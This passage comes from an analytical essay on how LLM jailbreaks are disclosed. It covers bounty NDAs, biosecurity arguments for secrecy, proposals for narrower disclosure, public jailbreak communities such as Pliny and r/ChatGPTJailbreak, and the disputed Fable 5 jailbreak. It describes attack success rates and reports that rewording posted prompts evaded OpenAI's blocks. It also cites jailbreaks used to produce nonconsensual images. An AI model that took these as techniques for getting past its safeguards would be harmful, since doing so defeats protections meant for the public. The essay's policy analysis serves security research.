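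Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced an earlier round of its weapons bounty, with rewards of up to $25,000, but gave no disclosure terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the programme's terms, which bar participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without ...". The rule therefore covers every level in the table of details, including the fact that a flaw once existed.

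Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks shows that it can work with jailbreak finders on more open terms. But an agreement to coordinate timing does little for finders if the vendor won't commit to a date. In its policy for software bugs, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it confirms in writing that they may. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline protects finders better because a vendor can't extend it by not responding.

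The biology NDAs also leave it unclear whether a finder may warn another company whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak. This is hard to defend even if one accepts every argument for withholding the details from the public. The first developer could warn the other company itself, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, that has an agreement for sharing such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

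### What permanent secrecy costs

When a report stays secret, people who haven't read it have to trust those who have. During the dispute over Fable 5, Katie Moussouris, one of the few outsiders to read the report, told *The Atlantic* that the model had refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems but had agreed to fix it (quoted in Willison, 2026). She thought the model was "working as intended". Moussouris said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, but Anthropic had chosen to show her the report. Other security experts could not check her description against the original while the models were offline.

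Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from checking a developer's favorable claims about its model. OpenAI bases its claim about Astra partly on external jailbreak testing. The claim may well be true, but if the testers have signed NDAs, they can't say whether they agree with it or disclose any serious flaw that OpenAI took months to fix. SecurityWeek reported a dispute in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Readers need at least the success criteria and some results to judge such a disagreement.

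Withholding details lets vendors avoid legitimate criticism. A company that fixes a jailbreak in three days looks the same from outside as one that takes a year, so neither gains much of a reputation for its work. Participants who think a company has wrongly rejected their report can't appeal to public opinion either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found complaints about this on the forum Hacker News after OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty. One potential participant wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". If many skilled people feel the same way, the NDA reduces the number of flaws OpenAI hears about.

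Researchers outside the programme may spend months rediscovering a weakness that a bounty participant has already reported to the developer. Some repetition is useful because it tests whether the fix works, but researchers cannot plan such tests without knowing what has been fixed.

A secret can also lose its value long before the NDA ends. If other people found half of all jailbreaks within 90 days, the faster of the two rates used earlier, fewer than one in 200 would still be secret after two years. At RAND's much lower rate for software, almost nine in ten would still be secret. Nobody knows the true rate for biology jailbreaks, but at the faster rate, a permanent NDA would, for most of its term, stop the finder from discussing something attackers already knew.

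### The case for silence about biology

Defenders of strict secrecy can answer that these drawbacks are small compared with the harm of a successful biological attack. In its 2025 report on protections against weapons misuse, Anthropic explains how it tries to stop an attacker from getting persistent guidance from a model. It considers several ways around its safeguards, including creating a highly effective universal jailbreak or obtaining somebody else's unpublished one, and judges them unlikely given those safeguards. Publishing such a jailbreak while it still worked anywhere would remove much of the difficulty on which that judgement depends.

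The report also acknowledges that the protections are weaker when an attacker needs relatively little guidance. In those cases, a jailbreak that works for an afternoon on one forgotten model could provide enough. A developer that has fixed its newest model can't rule this out.

Even a very small chance of catastrophe can outweigh the benefits of publication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a prompt adds a one in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. That is ten expected deaths. Developers and expert reviewers can see the prompt privately, so to be worthwhile, publication would have to save more than ten lives beyond those saved by private sharing, and it is difficult to see how it would.

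This is a strong argument for withholding exact prompts and harmful outputs, and sometimes the mechanism as well. It does little to justify secrecy about how many universal jailbreaks a developer received, how long it took to fix them or how often they still work. An attacker can't build anything from those figures. They might encourage someone to keep looking for a jailbreak, but developers already signal that jailbreaks may exist by offering bounties for them. The biology NDAs therefore keep much more secret than their best justification requires.

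### Between silence and full publication

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs that cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a reasonable disclosure period had passed. They could also report the flaw to governments and other developers at any time. This would remove most of the drawbacks of the current agreements while keeping the dangerous text private. The developer would still need some say over what counts as "general terms", especially for simple jailbreaks.

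Experts who are given access can check the details that remain secret. A reviewer could receive the prompt, the logs and a way to run the model, then publish an opinion on whether the flaw was serious and whether the fix works. The developer should not appoint the reviewer or be able to block an unfavourable opinion. Otherwise the public has to rely on an expert chosen by one side, much as it did with Moussouris.

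Finders also want credit, and they can establish that they were first without revealing the attack. Maple and colleagues suggest timestamped submissions. One way to make them is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the fingerprint. If the finder later shows the report to a reviewer, the reviewer can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the date of publication. (The finder should first add some random characters to the report, so that nobody can test guesses against the fingerprint.)

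Delaying publication works less predictably for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Software users gradually install a patch, so publishing the details usually becomes safer with time. 0DIN's figures suggest that most jailbreaks also stop working as developers replace their models. But a few survive, and a more capable model with downloadable weights might be released during the delay and turn out to be vulnerable. Even after a year, somebody has to test the prompt again on the models then in use before publishing it.

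A review date is therefore better than an automatic release date for the most dangerous details. It would also require the company to justify continued secrecy, whereas under the current biology NDAs a researcher has to persuade the company to permit publication. If the prompt had appeared on social media by then, the company would have very little reason to keep it secret.

Publishing totals would help even if every prompt stayed secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearing house to report how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Developers already publish some totals when it suits them. In early 2025, Anthropic announced that 183 people had taken part in a test of its classifiers, and that a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. A regular report would also need to include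 flaws that remain open. Otherwise, a developer could report ten fixes, nine of them made within a week, without mentioning an eleventh jailbreak that it had left open for a year.

Suppose a developer fixes a universal biology jailbreak on 1 March 2027. That week, it could announce that the flaw existed, which of its models were affected, and how often the jailbreak worked before and after the fix. Other developers would receive the prompt privately at the same time and have 60 days to protect their own models. On 30 April, the finder could publish a general account of the mechanism if an independent biosecurity expert agreed that it was not a recipe. On 1 March 2028, the expert would run the prompt again on the leading hosted and downloadable models. If it still worked on a model that could give real help with a weapon, the prompt would stay secret for another year, and the developer would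 say so publicly. The answers the model gave the finder would stay secret whatever the result.

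## Publishing at once: public jailbreak communities

Many people who find jailbreaks post the prompts on social networks or in chat groups instead of reporting them to the developer. Some prompts appear within hours of a model's release, and the developer finds out when everyone else does. This is full disclosure, and it has been common for jailbreaks since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

### Who posts jailbreaks

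In December 2022 and January 2023, when the activity had no settled name, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). They approached the most active posters first and asked each to suggest others. Participants included security testers, professors, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it in their own time because they were curious or found it fun, and many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly.

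One participant thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter, now X, were really active in jailbreaking. Others shared their results on Reddit or in private groups on Discord and Slack. Even the professionals whom companies paid to attack their models based their methods partly on what they saw on Twitter.

Members expected each other to share results and credit other people's ideas. One participant, who had written a blog post collecting jailbreaks, stressed that most of the examples were other people's work. Attention was part of the reward, and one participant's tweet reached about 100,000 people. Only one participant reported being criticised for publicising jailbreaks, and only once. Inie and colleagues studied people who shared their work openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal.

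Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger group in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared a jailbreak only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days.

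Reddit and Discord were the main places to share jailbreaks until August 2023. From September, over three quarters of jailbreaks appeared on websites that collect prompts. Fortune (2023) reported that visitors to Jailbreak Chat, an early site of this kind, could submit jailbreaks, try them and vote on them. The site's creator, Alex Albert, compared getting a forbidden answer to unlocking the next level of a video game.

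Some groups shared jailbreaks only among themselves. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking each other not to repost prompts in public, where they might attract attention. This is almost the reverse of coordinated disclosure, because the finders share the jailbreaks with each other and hide them from the vendor.

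The best-known public jailbreaker uses the name Pliny the Liberator. In a 2024 interview with VentureBeat, Pliny said they had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier, with no previous experience. Pliny posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o within hours of its launch, and anyone could use it by copying and pasting the text until OpenAI blocked it.

Pliny also belongs to groups with their own rules. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI* summarises a podcast interview in which Pliny and a colleague described BASI, an open Discord community, and BT6, a smaller hacker collective. Latent Space, which produced the podcast, says BT6 has 28 members who are vetted for skill and integrity and commit to "radical transparency". Pliny did not take part in a $30,000 Anthropic bounty after complaining about a software bug, faulty judging and changing goals, and wanted the challenge data made public.

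### Reddit and X change their rules

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew from about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it to over 229,000 by December 2025, when Reddit banned it. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), members got no warning, and the ban notice cited a rule against interfering with the normal use of Reddit.

A Reddit spokesperson later pointed to a different rule, which prohibited intimate images made without consent. The Star (2025) described an investigation by WIRED magazine, which found forum members exchanging prompts that made Google's Gemini alter photographs of women. One member posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, and another member supplied it. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED asked about them. It is unclear whether the images or the jailbreaks themselves led to the ban.

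X changed its terms of service the same month. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) mentions only new prohibitions on interfering with its services, but Pliny noticed that the full text, in force from 15 January 2026, names jailbreaking and prompt injection. PiunikaWeb reported that violators could lose their accounts, and that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was removing collections of jailbreaks. The new terms have not stopped people from posting about other companies' models on X, as Pliny did in June 2026.

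When a forum closes, its members continue elsewhere. Many of the Reddit users moved to Discord, where outsiders see less. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* links to a 404 Media report about a Telegram group that was making explicit images of women without their consent. Reddit had good reason to act against such images, but developers and researchers also lost a place to see new jailbreaks. One participant in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of researchers, had used forum discussions as data on how people attack chatbots.

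### How long a posted jailbreak works

Inie and colleagues noticed methods failing from one week to the next during their two months of interviews. Shen and colleagues tested this systematically. They sorted the jailbreaks into families with similar wording, chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest, and combined each prompt with 390 forbidden questions, asking every question five times. The table shows the results for three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT.

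| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average for the 55 common prompts | Best common prompt | Average for 129 less common prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% |

(The model answered many questions without a jailbreak because the list included topics such as legal advice and political campaigning, on which it rarely refused.)

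The posted jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March, so many of them probably lasted for months. By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak than without one. It refused to add one and one when the question came with a known jailbreak. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts.

The safeguard depended heavily on the prompts' exact wording. Small changes raised the average success rate from 10% to as much as 39%, and the best prompt's from 48% to 86%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat a prompt's original success rate. OpenAI had therefore blocked the posted prompts but not their variants. Three of the less common prompts, two of them from Discord, still worked over 80% of the time unchanged. Users who kept their prompts off public sites may have been right to do so, though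 three prompts are weak evidence.

A block also protects only the versions that have it. Tests on the March version included prompts that first appeared in December, so some customers could evidently still use that version after OpenAI had protected the newer one.

These figures are three years old, and 0DIN's tests of its collected jailbreaks on newer models show that developers have improved since. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examined real conversations and found that users kept trying jailbreaks at a steady rate while newer models gave fewer toxic answers. The attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations and did not become more complex over time.

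A jailbreak's popularity and its time online are poor guides to whether it still works. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on Jailbreak Chat to estimate which prompts people used during 2023, and found that different prompts dominated in turn. Users may drop a prompt because it has stopped working or because they have seen a newer one. One of the most effective jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues studied stayed online for more than 240 days, but a prompt can stay online long after the vendor has blocked it.

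### Which arguments for full disclosure carry over

People who publish jailbreaks immediately often say that vendors ignore private reports. They have some evidence for this, including xAI's silence after Barton-Cooper's report. Shen and colleagues notified four model developers, including OpenAI, but only LMSYS had acknowledged the notification by the time they submitted their paper.

Software researchers had the same complaint, and publicity did get vendors to patch sooner. It can also work on a company that runs its own model, because the company can retrain a guardrail within weeks. But the company can end the bad publicity fastest by blocking the posted text, which may do little about the flaw. If people have already downloaded the model, publicity can't get their copies fixed. A finder whose report goes unanswered can pressure the vendor without giving attackers the prompt by publishing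 the report's date, the affected model and the jailbreak's success rate.

Others publish because they refuse to sign the non-disclosure agreements that come with some bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a choice between keeping findings secret indefinitely and posting them on X, which many jailbreakers prefer. Supporters of full disclosure in software likewise didn't want vendors to decide what researchers could say. This is a good reason not to sign, but someone who has signed nothing can still email the developer, wait 60 days and then publish, so it doesn't explain why a finder would publish on the first day.

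Legal risk may also explain some of the hurry to publish. Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's rules, so a finder may feel safer posting under a pseudonym than sending the developer a signed account of what they did.

Some jailbreakers object to refusals because they see them as censorship. Inie and colleagues used "censorship" and "unwanted safety" as labels when they sorted their interviews, and Pliny speaks of "liberating" models. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of roughly 900 people, 120 said they had jailbroken a chatbot to get specific information. About as many said they had done it for entertainment or to explore what the chatbot could do.

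The censorship argument has no real equivalent in the software debate, where both sides wanted the bug fixed. It is closer to the reasoning of early iPhone owners, who "jailbroke" their phones to remove Apple's restrictions. People who jailbreak models for this reason consider the refusal itself the flaw, so they have no reason to report a jailbreak to the vendor, and a shorter embargo wouldn't persuade them to. Their position is reasonable when a model refuses to help a novelist with a violent scene. It is much weaker when the output harms somebody else, like the woman in the sari.

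The argument that carries over best is that users deserve to know how weak the safeguards are. In 1994, the administrator who posted to Bugtraq wanted to know whether particular machines were vulnerable. One of Inie and colleagues' participants argued similarly that because prompt injection had no fix, developers had to know about it to avoid building some applications. The lack of a patch makes this argument stronger, since avoiding the risk may be a user's only protection.

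But most users need only a warning. The administrator could use technical details to check a machine, whereas a parent choosing a chatbot gains nothing from the exact text of a jailbreak. Companies that run their own guardrails do need the prompt for testing, but a finder or coordinator can send it to them privately.

Pliny also argues that guardrails are "security theater", because freely available models are close behind the ones that companies try to lock down. This resembles Schneier's argument against secrecy in software. Keeping a jailbreak secret achieves little if it is easy to find or if a freely available model gives the same answer. But one of these conditions has to hold for the particular jailbreak, and a finder who posts within hours has had little time to check.

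### What a ready-made prompt adds

The main objection to posting a jailbreak is that it helps people who couldn't have written one. This objection was weaker in 2023. Inie and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people tried to jailbreak models, and those without special training often succeeded. If most users could write their own jailbreaks, a posted prompt saved them little time.

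A prompt that defeats a well-defended model is far more useful than one that defeats a weakly defended model, because it can save even an expert hours of work. As safeguards improve, each new jailbreak takes more skill to find but may be just as easy to copy, so the case for publishing exact prompts gets weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise vendors' secrecy at length, but they also think it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has blocked it.

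Still, a public post is better than a secret sale, because the developer can at least see the post and block the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher might sell one on the black market. They also warn that frustrated finders may publish to retaliate or to force a quick fix, and mention a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. Vendors that want fewer public jailbreaks should therefore answer private reports.

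### Pliny and Fable 5

Public posts often lack the evidence to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Pliny announced on X that the model had been "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted several screenshots and the model's supposed system prompt. Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

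Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It had also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

Part of the dispute was about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic said that Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. Anthropic's definition of a real jailbreak required getting past the separate classifiers and obtaining meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Many people would call any way around a refusal a jailbreak, so Pliny's claim could be true in the ordinary sense without meeting Anthropic's definition.

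They also had a factual disagreement that a better definition would not have settled. Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a user could easily mistake an answer from Opus for one from Fable. Anthropic could check its logs, but it had an obvious interest in the result, and readers had only its word and Pliny's screenshots. If Anthropic was right that the answers added nothing to public sources, the hacking examples would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's own severity scale, however many people saw the post.

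Schneier (2026) wrote without qualification in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the model's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". At least one outside reader, Katie Moussouris, read Amazon's separate report, and Pliny's claim needed a similar check. Pliny could have given an independent expert the full conversations, and Anthropic could have let the same expert see which model wrote each answer.
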